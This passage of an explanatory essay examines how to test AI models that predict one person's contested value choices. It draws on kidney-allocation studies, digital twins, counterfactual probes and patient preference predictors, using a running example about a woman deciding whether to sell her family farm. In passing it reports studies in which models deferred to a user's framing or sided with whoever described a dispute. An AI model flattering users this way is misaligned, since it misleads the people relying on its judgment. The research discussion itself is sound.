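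The difference between hypothetical and real choices has no standard correction. Real stakes seem to have made people more concerned with total harm in the mouse experiment, but more selfish in FeldmanHall and colleagues' electric-shock experiment. Maya stands to inherit part of the farm, so concern for her father and concern for her own finances could lead her to different choices. An evaluator may be able to reduce this difference by including actual sums, a deadline and the relatives who would be angry in the invented cases.

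### Studies that score individual predictions

The most direct test would score predictions of the same people's routine and contested choices separately. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, came close to this with 50 simulated patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each simulated patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. GPT-4 predicted 20 of each patient's answers from the other 28.

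GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time when every patient's examples came from the same 28 questions and 69.9% when the researchers picked the questions at random. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off. GPT-4 did better on questions where the treatments differed more noticeably. This pattern should worry a developer, though the study's abstract does not give the size of the difference.

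Some loss of accuracy on close questions is unavoidable. In a follow-up that they presented in 2026, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team generated 605 synthetic patients with varied preferences from a type of statistical model called a mixed logit. In such a model, the probability that a patient picks the option with the higher score depends on the gap $g$ between the two scores:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

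The patient picks the better option 88% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.4. Even a predictor that knew the patient's weights perfectly would be wrong on 40% of the closer questions. An evaluator should therefore compare accuracy on each kind of case with the highest accuracy possible for that kind. On the contested kidney pairs, participants gave their usual answer about 87% of the time. If Maya is similar, her inconsistency could explain a drop in the model's accuracy from 98% to the high eighties. If accuracy dropped to 60%, errors in the model would account for the rest.

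In the follow-up, each simulated patient made six choices between donor kidneys, and GPT-4 predicted one of them. Its accuracy was 75.5% when it saw one of the patient's other choices and 80.0% when it saw all five, so accuracy held up when patients differed in what they wanted. But the researchers did not report separate results for hard and easy choices, or how accurate it would have been to guess the most popular option. A formula also produced the simulated patients' answers, so these patients could not use thresholds, change their minds or ask for more information, all of which people did in the kidney interviews.

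In the follow-up, GPT-4's average confidence with five examples was about 79 out of 100, close to its accuracy. The two would also be close if GPT-4 were 79% confident about every choice, easy or hard. Maya's agent needs to identify the choices it is likely to get wrong, so that it can ask her about them.

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether language models could predict real people's choices. Each of 132 participants had made 40 choices between randomly generated kidney patients, and the models were shown 20 of a participant's choices and asked to predict the other 20. They were right between 51% and 64% of the time, and seeing the examples did not consistently improve their accuracy. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, so the examples did contain useful information about the individual. These scores combine easy and hard choices, so the network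 could have been much less accurate than 82% on the hard ones.

In another experiment, participants could choose to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the participants' combined answers. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the participant had picked a patient, and the models failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the participant had chosen the coin. If Maya's agent made similar errors, it would often ask her about decisions she found easy and decide for her in the cases that troubled her.

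*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) goes against the general pattern. It compared language models' relationship advice with that of Reddit users and found the largest differences on the posts where users agreed most. On those posts, the users overwhelmingly recommended leaving the partner, often because of controlling behaviour, while the models sympathised and avoided telling people what to do. A very cautious model can therefore fail on cases that people find obvious. If Maya is blunt with relatives who take advantage of her, her agent could get her routine choices wrong for the same reason.

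The other exception is the policy questions in Ahn and colleagues' analysis, where people disagree but the language model captured individual views relatively well. Accuracy seems more likely to carry over to a contested choice if the person has already made related choices. Maya has divided many bills with relatives, so her record may be a better guide to a dispute about how to share the cost of their father's care than to one about the farm.

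### Sorting the cases before scoring them

To report separate scores, the evaluator should decide which of Maya's choices are contested before seeing the predictions. Otherwise, the evaluator would be tempted to call a case contested because the model got it wrong.

One way to separate routine choices from contested ones is to measure how much other people disagree. Boerstler and colleagues called a pair of patients uncontroversial if more than 90% of participants chose the same patient, and controversial if fewer than 75% did. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) takes dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and grades each on a continuous scale from 0.5, when commenters are evenly split, to 1.0, when they all agree. A panel of strangers could grade Maya's decisions the same way, but the grade would not show whether Maya herself found a decision difficult.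 For example, the kidney participant who disregarded work hours and waiting time decided quickly on a pair that divided the group 14 to 6.

Another way is to count conflicts between the features of the options. In their repeat-testing study, Keswani and colleagues wrote some pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured one patient and others in which the features split four against four. People disagreed more on pairs with more trade-offs. This count can also mislead, because a person who cares only about years of life will find a four-against-four split easy.

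Using the value model's own scores to identify difficult choices is circular. The model that puts property first scores the sale of the farm at −0.6, the same as the other model's score for the loan to the cousin, so by its scores the sale is a fairly easy decision. It is safer to ask Maya how hard she found each decision when she makes it, and to report results separately for choices that divided the panel and choices that she found hard.

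### How many contested cases one person can supply

Suppose the model correctly predicts 14 of 20 contested decisions. Its accuracy is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The model might be no better than a coin flip on Maya's contested choices, or nearly as accurate as her own consistency would allow. Flipping a coin for each decision would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time.

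The number of cases needed for a margin of error $m$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy. For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 323 cases. A margin of ten points still requires 81. If only a tenth of Maya's decisions are contested, she would have to record about 3,230 decisions to supply 323 contested ones. At one decision a day, this would take almost nine years, by which time her earlier answers might no longer represent her.

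Published averages can make the problem look smaller than it is. The interval around Cheng and colleagues' 70.5% extended only about two points on either side because it combined predictions for 50 synthetic patients. For a single patient they had 20 predictions, as in Maya's example, so the margin was nearly 20 points. Their follow-up had only one prediction per patient, which gives almost no information about how well the model would do for that patient in general.

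Short invented choices are quicker to collect. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' repeat-testing study took about 22 minutes to answer 60 kidney questions, so five sessions produced 300 answers per person in under two hours, but only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five. Some of the questions would have been easy, because the researchers generated most of the pairs at random. A family dispute takes longer to read and think about than a list of eight facts about two patients. Because the disputes would be imaginary, a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of what Maya says she would do, which may differ from what she would actually do.

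Asking Maya about the same 20 dilemmas many times would not solve the problem either. If she answered each of them 15 times, the evaluator would have 300 answers and a better idea of her usual view of each dilemma, but the model might still happen to suit those 20 better than others.

The evaluator could instead use other people's contested choices, which are much easier to collect in large numbers. Keswani and colleagues tried a version of this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's kidney answers. It made more errors than models trained on each participant's own answers. This is weak evidence against the idea because GPT-2 is an old model. A better method might start from the group's answers and adjust them to the individual, but the adjustment would still depend on how many contested decisions that individual had made.

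Showing that the model does worse on contested choices takes fewer cases than measuring its accuracy on them precisely. Suppose the model predicts 39 of 40 routine decisions and 14 of 20 contested ones. The difference is 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 50 points. That is enough to conclude that the model does worse on Maya's contested choices, so her agent should not rely on the model's overall score when deciding whether to act alone. But 20 contested cases are far too few to tell whether the model would be right about two-thirds of disputes or four-fifths.

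## Probes with altered and unfamiliar cases

Maya cannot supply hundreds of contested decisions, so each test case has to reveal more about the model than a random one would. An evaluator can choose or write probes, which are test cases that differ from her record in a known way. Probes that differ more from the record can resemble the farm dilemma more closely, but it is harder to find answers to score them against.

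| Probe | Example for Maya | Source of the expected answer | What a correct prediction shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded case | The same loan, with the two options in reverse order | The evaluator, who judges that the versions are equivalent | The wording did not affect the prediction |
| One changed feature (a counterfactual probe) | The same loan, to a cousin who never repaid the last one | Maya, when the evaluator asks her | The model treats that feature as she does |
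| Held-out topic or value conflict | Every decision that set her father's care against property | Her record | What the model learned elsewhere carries over |
| Later date | Decisions she made after the developer built the model | Her record, once she has decided | The model is not yet out of date |
| Invented dilemma | A family must close its shop to pay for a child's treatment | Maya, who has to imagine it | The model predicts what she says about an unfamiliar conflict |

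An out-of-distribution probe is any case of a kind absent from the data used to build the model, such as a case from a held-out topic or an invented dilemma.

### Rewordings that should change nothing

Suppose the model predicts that Maya will lend the money when "lend" is listed first and refuse when it is listed second. At least one prediction is wrong, and the evaluator knows this without asking her.

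Language models often contradict themselves when a moral scenario is altered. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small models to reason according to one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, and gave them three versions of each scenario. They translated the responses into logical statements and checked pairs of responses for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from near zero to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. These rates are rough because each model produced only three pairs per scenario. The versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may have been reasonable answers to different questions.

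Passing a rewording test is much weaker evidence, because a model that always predicts "sell" will pass every one. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, showed that a model can become more consistent without judging any better. They trained a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated more highly. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's 6.6% of the time. But on fables with an agreed moral, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The trained model also accepted a user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%.

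Putting four chosen examples in the original model's prompt reduced the reversals further, to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. Even randomly chosen examples reduced the reversals to 4.3%. Consistency under reordering therefore seems to be easy to produce and a poor measure of judgment. When each side in turn described the same conflict, the trained model sided with whoever was describing it 44% of the time. This matters for Maya's dispute because her agent will also read her brother's version of events.

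This study tested general moral judgment, but the distinction between consistency and validity also applies to a model of one person. A model could give the same prediction about the farm under every rewording and be wrong about Maya each time. She may also be less consistent than the model. Slovic's gamblers often chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, so a faithful model of such a person would give different answers to questions that look equivalent. The evaluator should also ask Maya some of the reworded questions, and treat a rewording as harmless only if it leaves her answers unchanged.

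### Changing one feature

A counterfactual probe tests whether the model has learned the reason for a choice or something that happened to accompany it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options thoroughly, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could learn to recommend good explainers or family doctors, and the patient's record would be consistent with either.

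Their experiment deliberately created such coincidences. A language model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoided harm and used formal language to one that was fair and informal. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding informal tool or a fair formal one. Across nine models, predictions followed the value in 30% of cases and the surface feature in the other 70%. Forty examples were no better than five. Instructing the models to follow the underlying value raised the share of predictions that did so to 33%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%.

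The examples fitted someone who preferred formal language just as well as someone who wanted to avoid harm, and there was no real user to say which was right. A model with no preference would have followed the value half the time, so the result shows a preference for surface features rather than a measured error rate. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models did well when told which value each option reflected, so the difficult part seems to be inferring the value from choices. A developer could therefore ask Maya to name the values behind some of her decisions and include her answers in the prompt.

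For Maya, the evaluator could start from the grandfather's tractor that she sold to pay for her father's hearing aids, and alter one feature at a time:

| Version of the case | Maya's answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | Sell | Sell |
| The buyer is a dealer instead of a neighbour | Sell | Sell |
| The money would pay for her father's holiday | Keep | Keep |
| Her father had asked her never to sell the tractor | Keep | Sell |

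The model correctly ignores the buyer and responds to what the money is for, but it gives too little weight to her father's request. If none of her recorded decisions involved such a request, a held-out test could not have revealed this error. If he has also asked her to keep the farm, the developer has a specific reason to distrust the model's prediction about the farm. The evaluator needs important alterations to catch a model that never changes its prediction, and irrelevant ones to catch a model that always does.

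If Maya is about as stable on contested cases as the kidney participants were, her answers will differ nearly a quarter of the time when she is asked the same question twice, so a single changed answer could be noise. The evaluator should ask both versions again on different days before concluding that her father's request changed her answer.

Changing one detail of a case can also change what the model assumes about other details. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn that telling a language model someone is 65 may lead it to make assumptions about their retirement, health and income. Similarly, a model told that Maya's father wanted to keep the tractor might infer that the tractor was valuable. Stating the tractor's price in both versions would prevent that inference.

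The expected answer also has to come from the person being modeled. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied how serious a wrongdoing was and how close the wrongdoer was to the person deciding whether to report it. The language models broadly favored reporting serious acts more and close relations less, as earlier research on people would suggest. But the study collected no human answers to the same scenarios, so it could not assess accuracy. Even a model whose answers shifted the way people's do on average could be wrong about Maya, who may hold close relatives to a higher standard.

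### Unseen topics and later dates

Withholding a whole topic tests whether the model can apply Maya's values to a new area. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this and also tested their models on answers from a later date. They modeled each of 500 people from a long-running panel of Dutch households, using background facts and answers to one-off surveys before 2023. The models then predicted each person's 2023 answers to recurring surveys on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics, without seeing that person's earlier answers to those surveys.

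With no information about the person, a language model matched 47.8% of answers exactly. Adding background facts raised this to between 48.6% and 51.5%, depending on the model. The best system also used a summary of the person's past answers and looked up those most relevant to each question, and it reached 53.6%. All the information about the person added less than six percentage points. The comparison is also lenient, because always giving the most common human answer would probably have scored higher than a model that had to guess what people say. The models did best on questions that most people answered alike, and worst on questions with varied answers and on people with rare patterns of answers.

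Claims about new cases often rest on cases that differ only slightly from familiar ones. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of 20 new products 30 new respondents would buy. Selecting the relevant evidence from each person's survey, instead of supplying all of it, raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. The task stayed the same, so the study claims no transfer to other kinds of question. Averaging results over several topics can also hide poor results on one of them, such as the economic games in Park and colleagues' study.

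There is some evidence for wider transfer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that Centaur, a model specialised in human behaviour, predicted new participants better and generalised to new tasks and domains. This is encouraging for predicting people in general, but Maya's agent has the narrower task of inferring her view of one subject from her views of others, and the Dutch results suggest that this is still hard.

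Evaluators can also withhold decisions that involve one type of conflict, instead of decisions on one subject. For Maya, they would remove every decision in which her father's care competed with property, including the one about the tractor, and have the model predict those decisions from the rest. Of the tests her record allows, this is the most similar to predicting her decision about the farm, though she may have made only three or four such decisions.

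A test on later decisions checks whether the record has gone out of date. The developer can run one with little effort by storing the model's predictions and waiting for Maya to decide. Telling a model what has changed does not replace this test. Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers to a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic and added the date and current events to the prompt. For three language models, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point, although the models usually identified that information correctly.

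Models also tend to keep acting on preferences that people have revised. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, wrote conversations for 250 invented users whose preferences sometimes changed. Eight language models responded suitably in 83.1% of cases where a preference still held, but in only 47.9% of cases where the user had revised it. In about half of the cases with a revised preference, the model mainly acted on the old one. If Maya's views of her brother changed last year, her agent might keep treating him as she used to.

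### Patterns across many tasks

Most of these tests score one answer at a time. Zhang and Ma applied construct validation to digital twins, so they also checked whether the twins' answers formed the same patterns as people's. Using Twin-2K-500, they compared six language models on 17 tasks. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, similar to that of the original twins.

The patterns matched much less well. On individual questions, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks it was no better than chance. Sixteen tasks were classic experiments on biases in judgment, and the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects found in the same human sample. In one task about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse, partly because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. For five of the models, between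 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that the original twins reproduced about half of the effects.

Whether a missing bias is a fault depends on the agent's purpose. An agent meant to do what Maya would endorse on reflection may be right to ignore money already spent on the farm, but one meant to predict what she would do is wrong to leave out an influence that sways most people. The evaluator has to decide which standard applies before counting these results for or against the model.

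The twins' answers also varied less than people's, and the predictions were too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Some of this is expected, because any predictor with little information can reduce its average error by staying close to the middle. But if Maya is unusually attached to the land, the model will probably predict a milder attachment, which could be enough to change its answer from "keep" to "sell".

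In further tests on personality questionnaires, the relevance of the information mattered more than the amount: twins given only the answers most closely related to personality did nearly as well as those given everything. For a developer with an hour of Maya's time, this suggests asking about land, inheritance and promises rather than collecting another hundred unrelated answers. On one questionnaire, however, more than half of the questions contributed to the personality scores differently for twins and for people, so a twin could have the right score for the wrong reasons. Correcting the twins' average answers with human data removed most of the difference in average scores but did little to improve the correlations on individual questions.

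### Invented dilemmas

When nothing in the record resembles the case, the evaluator has to write a new dilemma, which should force a real choice. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took their training dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check whether the character could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. A draft about Maya could easily fail this check. If a family in the story could lease its land and pay for the care home from the rent, choosing the lease would reveal little about which value comes first.

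Only Maya can supply the expected answer to an invented dilemma, and the evaluator should record the model's prediction before asking her. If the dilemma is too similar to her real one about the farm, she may settle her view of the real one while answering, and the test would then change what it was meant to predict. Stories about a shop, a house or a family boat can raise the same conflict with less risk of this.

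### Asking where equally good models disagree

Many models can fit a person's routine decisions, and the evaluator can use the differences between them to choose probes. Suppose a developer fits four models that match Maya's record equally well. The first gives care a weight of 0.4 and property 0.6. The other three give care 0.7 and property 0.3, but one also has an absolute rule against breaking a promise to her father, and another has an absolute rule against selling land the family has worked for generations.

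| Case | Care 0.4 | Care 0.7 | Care 0.7, keeps promises | Care 0.7, keeps family land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair her father's roof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sell a recently bought field for home help, with equal gain and loss | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sell cheap shares she promised him to keep, for an operation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sell a small strip of family land for an operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
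| Sell the farm, which she promised him to keep | No | Yes | No | No |

Asking about the roof would not help choose between the models, but each of the next three cases separates one model from the rest. If Maya would sell the field, the shares and the strip of land, only the second model fits all her answers, and it predicts that she will sell the farm. Her answers are noisy, so no single answer eliminates a model. With a stability of 87%, one answer favours the models that predicted it by about 0.87 to 0.13, or nearly seven to one. Two similar probes with the same result would favour them by about 45 to one, if her lapses are independent.

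Before Maya answers anything, three of the four models predict that she will keep the farm. This does not mean there is a 75% chance that she will, because the developer chose which models to include and could have added ten more that predict she will sell.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement

When two models disagree about a choice with two options, one of them must be wrong. For any set of such choices,

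$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2s$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the models' error rates, $d$ is the share of cases on which they disagree, and $s$ is the share on which both are wrong. The evaluator can measure $d$ without any answers from Maya. Suppose two models each predicted 80% of her recorded decisions but disagree on 12 of 20 invented dilemmas. Their error rates on the dilemmas must add up to at least 60%, so their average accuracy there is at most 70%, whatever she would say. (This assumes that each dilemma has one right answer.)

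Agreement gives no such guarantee, because $s$ is unknown. If the models disagree on only two of the 20 dilemmas, their average error could be as low as 5% or as high as 95%.

Models built from the same record or similar training data are likely to share errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models and found that pairs agreed 74% of the time on average, although the models followed the user's value only 30% of the time. If each model had independently followed the value on 30% of questions, two models would have agreed on about 58%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company (76.8%) than between models from different companies (72.2%). A majority vote would therefore have done little to correct the models' shared preference for surface features.

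The four models of Maya could share an error too. All of them leave out her relationship with her brother, so if her decision depends on it, they could agree and be wrong. Combining different kinds of model, such as a fitted equation and a language model working from an interview, makes this less likely. The evaluator should also ask Maya about some cases where all the models agree, because a surprising answer would expose an error that comparing the models can't reveal.

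### When the agent should abstain

If the models disagree, the agent can ask Maya. If it cannot reach her, it has reason to abstain, either by leaving the decision to someone else or by postponing it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes two measures for systems that may decline to answer. Coverage is how often the system answers, and selective risk is how often it is wrong when it does. An agent that decides 14 of 20 disputes and gets two of them wrong has a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 14%. The evaluator needs both figures, since an agent could keep its risk low by deciding only trivial matters.

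*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a digital twin that answered survey questions for a crowd worker when its confidence was above 75% and otherwise passed them to the worker. It answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. An error of that size may be acceptable in a survey, but near the middle of the scale it can be the difference between approval and refusal. The researchers also recorded the twin's hidden predictions for the questions it passed to the worker. Comparing its errors on the two sets shows whether the threshold is useful. If the errors are similar, the threshold only reduces the number of questions the twin answers.

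A language model's stated confidence is a poor basis for the threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16 to 27 percentage points across four models. Calibrated confidence scores had a gap of 3 to 11 points. But calibration needs cases with known answers, and most of Maya's are routine, so a correction that works for shared bills may leave the model overconfident about the farm.

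Personalisation methods can differ in this respect. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compared ways of giving a language model information about 50 synthetic users, including looking up their past texts and fine-tuning on them. Some questions asked for facts missing from the user's history. The method that best reproduced users' style was worse calibrated. The test concerned facts rather than values, but the result is a reason not to trust an agent just because it sounds like Maya.

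The type of question may be a better guide. Jia and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a digital persona's answer would match the person's. The persona was right about 53% of the time. The second model used the question's topic and format and the person's background to tell right answers from wrong ones with 70.5% accuracy. An evaluator could combine these warning signs with disagreement between models, although the second model also needs training on questions with known answers.

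A language model that is allowed to abstain may still never do so. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third option in the kidney choices, four of the models never took it at either the lowest or the highest randomness setting. Dey and colleagues found a similar problem in conversations where the user's preference was uncertain. People who read these conversations mostly preferred a reply that asked a question, checked the preference or kept the options open. The language models wrote such a reply only 36.9% of the time, though they picked one from four candidates 82.4% of the time. When the researchers specified a strategy, the models followed it on 95% of turns.

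This suggests that the language model should not decide when to abstain. A separate rule could compare the predictions of several value models and make the agent ask or wait whenever they differ. Maya should help set that rule, because abstaining has consequences too. While the agent waits, the farm remains unsold and the care home's bills keep arriving, so the outcome may be close to that of deciding to keep the farm.

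## Studies of deciding for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Doctors and relatives regularly choose treatment for patients who cannot say what they want, and medical researchers have long tested how well relatives predict the patient's choice. In many countries the guiding standard is substituted judgement, under which the surrogate tries to decide as the patient would. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide this standard into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh the options. The second is the moral claim that others ought to make that decision. Tests of how accurately relatives predict a patient's choice address only the first part.

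Most cases that need a surrogate's judgment are contested. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that if one treatment were clearly best, doctors could simply give it. The patient's values matter most when the choice is between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Surrogate decisions are therefore more like Maya's decision about the farm than most survey questions are.

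### How well relatives predict

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports, citing a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, that surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. Wilkinson and colleagues report that surrogates misidentified end-of-life preferences in a third or more of cases. They also cite another study in which surrogates correctly predicted whether patients would want to take part in research only a little over half the time.

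Researchers cannot obtain such figures from unconscious patients, so they describe a hypothetical illness to people who can still answer, record which treatment each would want, and ask a relative to predict the answer. Suppose S, the young woman whose family disagreed about tube feeding, had taken part with her husband a year before her cardiac arrest. If his prediction had matched her answer, he would have shown that he knew what she thought, while healthy, about a condition she had only imagined.

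On a question with two options, the relatives' 68% accuracy is 36% of the way from a coin flip to a perfect score. If patients gave their usual answer only 87% of the time, as participants did on the contested kidney pairs, the ceiling would be 87%, and 68% would be about halfway from a coin flip to that ceiling. These studies also need an item-mean baseline. If 68% of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always predicted refusal would do as well as the relatives.

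Surrogates may also be doing something other than predicting. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues in which 5,965 people read about seriously ill older adults and said what the surrogate should choose. The table shows how often they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

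| Patient's advance directive | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

Even when a patient with dementia had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, survey respondents recommended it less than half of the time. They may have doubted that the patient still wanted it, or they may have replaced the patient's wishes with their own view that a longer life with dementia was not worth having. Because the patients were fictional, there is no way to tell who was wrong. But the survey suggests that many surrogates could err in the same direction, in which case consulting more relatives would not help.

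### From population statistics to personal records

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor that would predict a patient's treatment preferences only from characteristics such as age, sex and insurance status. In a large survey, a representative sample of people would say which treatments they would want in various situations. For a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, the prediction would be based on what similar respondents said about going into intensive care. In effect, the predictor is an item-mean baseline adjusted for demographics. Earp and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that it might well predict patients' preferences more accurately than most next of kin do.

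Critics objected that accurate prediction was not enough. In the strictest view, a decision for S should rest only on reasons and evidence that S herself would have considered, which excludes the choices of other women her age. Patients may also care how others reach the decision. S might have wanted her husband to decide even if a statistical formula predicted her answer better.

Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised predictor in 2024 in response to both objections. It would predict which treatment a patient would choose, how much the patient would want the family involved, and how certain and how strong these preferences were. It could draw on sources such as emails, health records, answers to hypothetical treatment questions during a check-up, or a series of trade-offs made in a phone game. One version would combine the two approaches by adapting a model trained on population surveys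 to the individual. In 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on their own prototype.

Starke and colleagues have built a related system using somewhat different machine-learning methods. Two of them, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a personalised predictor could soon overcome the technical problems of language models. The team's proof of concept reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which they described as on par with or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

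The lead over 68% is too small to mean much because the two figures come from different patients and different questions. Easier scenarios could produce it. "Up to" also indicates the best of several results, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also compare surrogates' accuracy with the 70.5% that GPT-4 scored on synthetic patients, but that comparison is weaker still because no real patient gave the answers. A fair comparison would have a relative, a population predictor and a personalised predictor all answer for the same patients in the same scenarios.

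A small comparison would leave much uncertain, even if it were fair. In an invented example, 12 patients each answer five scenarios. A model predicts 48 of the 60 answers (80%), while the patients' surrogates predict 33 (55%) unaided and 36 (60%) after seeing the model's predictions.

If the 60 answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 68% to 88% for the model, 42% to 67% for unaided surrogates and 47% to 71% for aided ones. The model's lead over unaided surrogates would be hard to attribute to chance, but the benefit of the aid comes from a difference of only three answers.

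But five answers from the same patient are not independent. If the model's successes and failures clustered moderately by patient (a correlation of 0.3), the 60 answers would be about as informative as 27 independent ones, and the model's interval would widen to roughly 62% to 91%. Twelve pairs would also be too few to show which patients' answers the model would predict poorly. To score so much lower than the model, the aided surrogates must have disagreed with its predictions in at least 12 of the 60 cases. An accurate model might therefore help little when a relative makes the final decision.

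### Agreement before and after seeing the advice

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* claims 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype but does not state when participants gave their agreement. It cites *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study that produced the same figure and explains how it arose.

Fifteen people aged 40 or over took part in workshops to train ACPAgent, a version of GPT-4o that recommends for or against cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Each participant listed the daily activities they valued and their goals of care, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed about CPR. In each, the participant made a choice, saw the agent's recommendation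 and reasons, and said whether they agreed with it. The agent used these responses in the next scenario.

Participants agreed with the recommendation in 65 of the 75 cases, which gives the 86.7%. In nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. It therefore matched the choices people made before seeing its advice in 56 of 75 cases, or 74.7%. The published decisions also allow a comparison with two simple rules:

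| Prediction | Matches with the participant's own choice |
|---|---|
| ACPAgent, all five scenarios | 56 of 75 (74.7%) |
| Most common choice in each scenario | 53 of 75 (70.7%) |
| ACPAgent, last four scenarios | 44 of 60 (73.3%) |
| Participant's choice in the previous scenario | 43 of 60 (71.7%) |

The agent did only slightly better than a rule that predicts the most common choice for everyone and a rule that repeats the person's last answer. The first rule has a small advantage because each participant's own choice counted toward the most common one. A study of 15 people is too small to show that the agent learned nothing about them, and Sim and colleagues designed it to explore what role people would want such an agent to have. But neither 86.7% nor 74.7% is good evidence that the agent captured the participants' individual values.

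In the nine reversals, the agent's reasons may have reminded people of something they cared about, persuaded them of something new, or sounded authoritative. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that the agent's apparent personalisation may have inflated trust. Approval afterwards is therefore a different kind of evidence from a correct prediction.

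Choo also argues that for a growing number of people the alternative to an AI system is a stranger or nobody, rather than a loving relative who knows them well. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. An agent could be less accurate and still improve on these alternatives, since Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* that estranged relatives and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance. But a personalised agent would still need to be more accurate than population statistics, which are also available for people without relatives.

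### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor cannot do what its designers want. They want its output to be as close as possible to what the patient would have chosen, and to be based on evidence of that patient's own beliefs and values rather than on statistics about other people.

If S's messages contain relevant evidence, such as a conversation with her sister about life support, her family can read it and doesn't need the predictor. Marchegiani thinks the predictor is also worse than the messages themselves, because fine-tuning loses their context and treats a remark made as a joke ten years ago like any other text. Earp and colleagues had suggested training more times on important records, but she replies that anyone who knows which records are important can read them.

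If S's messages contain no relevant evidence, the model still produces an answer, drawing on patterns in other people's writing. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. Even a correct prediction on that basis would fail the second criterion. It would also mislead S's husband, because it would be written in her style and he could not tell that it had little to do with her. With a population predictor, he would at least know that the answer came from statistics.

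Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for statements relevant to the decision, quote them word for word with their date, source and context, and sort them as for or against the treatment. Relatives and doctors would weigh this evidence.

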